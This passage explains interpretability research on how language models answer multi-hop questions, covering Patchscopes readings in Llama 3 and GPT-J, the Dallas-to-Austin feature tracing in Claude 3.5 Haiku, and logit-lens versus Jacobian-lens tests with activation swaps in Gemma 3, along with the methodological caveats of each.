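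The reversal is weaker on average. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the usual order. For four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6, but strictly filtering out unreliable readings shrank the gap to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers. In GPT-J, the other model tested, the four-hop answer still came about four layers after the first bridge.

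Patchscopes can also detect an entity by chance. In the procedure Liu and colleagues adopted from Biran and colleagues, the model writes three descriptions for every layer a state can be inserted into. That makes 96 descriptions per state in a 32-layer model, and the entity counts as found if any one of them mentions it. Liu and colleagues note that early layers tend to produce common names, such as countries and cities, which may match an answer by coincidence. Their filters address this problem but cannot remove it entirely.

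An early answer may also have little influence on the output. Liu and colleagues disturbed early-layer activity near the end of the question, where the answer had appeared. The effect was large in GPT-J, especially on longer chains, but much smaller in Llama 3, where disturbing the name at the start had more effect. The answer often came first in Llama 3, yet that early answer seems to have contributed little to the output.

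### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known case of a visible middle answer comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features activated which others.

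Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, these led to "Austin". A shortcut from the question to the answer operated alongside this two-step route.

They then suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. This weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

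This is strong evidence that the model can compute the capital from the state, because the experimenters changed only the middle answer and the model then gave the matching capital. We can infer little from this about how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successes. A model can also use both the shortcut and the compositional route for the same question, which makes it harder to sort questions into compositional and direct ones.

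*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) repeated the test on the version of Gemma 3 with four billion weights. The model answered 25 of 46 questions about US states correctly and 30 of 51 similar questions about countries. In most of its errors, it gave the bridge instead of the final answer, such as "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

They compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) had introduced to correct for the different formats that layers use. The Jacobian lens uses a matrix, J_ℓ, that describes how a small change in a state at layer ℓ changes the last layer's states at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. It computes W J_ℓ h_ℓ instead of the logit lens's W h_ℓ. It therefore shows words that the state makes the model more likely to write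 later, as well as the next word.

At the token "Dallas", the logit lens typically did not place the state among its top five words until layer 22 of 34, while the Jacobian lens did so from layer 7. Zahedi and colleagues then replaced the part of the model's hidden state at that token that represented Texas with one for California. Swaps of this kind at layer 21 made the model give the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, and swaps for countries at layer 18 succeeded in 98%. The model could therefore use a bridge entity that the logit lens did not yet show.

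The same could be true of the film directors. The middle layers may have represented Scorsese in a format that the logit lens can't decode. The second decoding tool makes this less likely, but it can also miss information.

The order of the readings was also misleading. At the end of the questions about countries, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as it would if the model had memorised each city's national capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's name almost always changed the answer to the new country's capital. The swap added the new country at four times the strength of the old one, though, so it shows that the model can find the capital through the country but not that it normally does. Without the swap, the model may still rely on the memorised link.

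A lens can also mislead in the opposite way, by showing the middle answer where the model isn't using it to find the final one. From layer 23, Texas was also readable at the last token of the prompt, which would suggest that the model was about to turn the state into its capital. But swapping the middle answer there produced the new capital in at most 8% of the US pairs and 22% of the others. On the Dallas question, swapping in California made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". It had already used the copy of Texas at the word "Dallas" to find the capital, and changing the later copy only changed which state it named.
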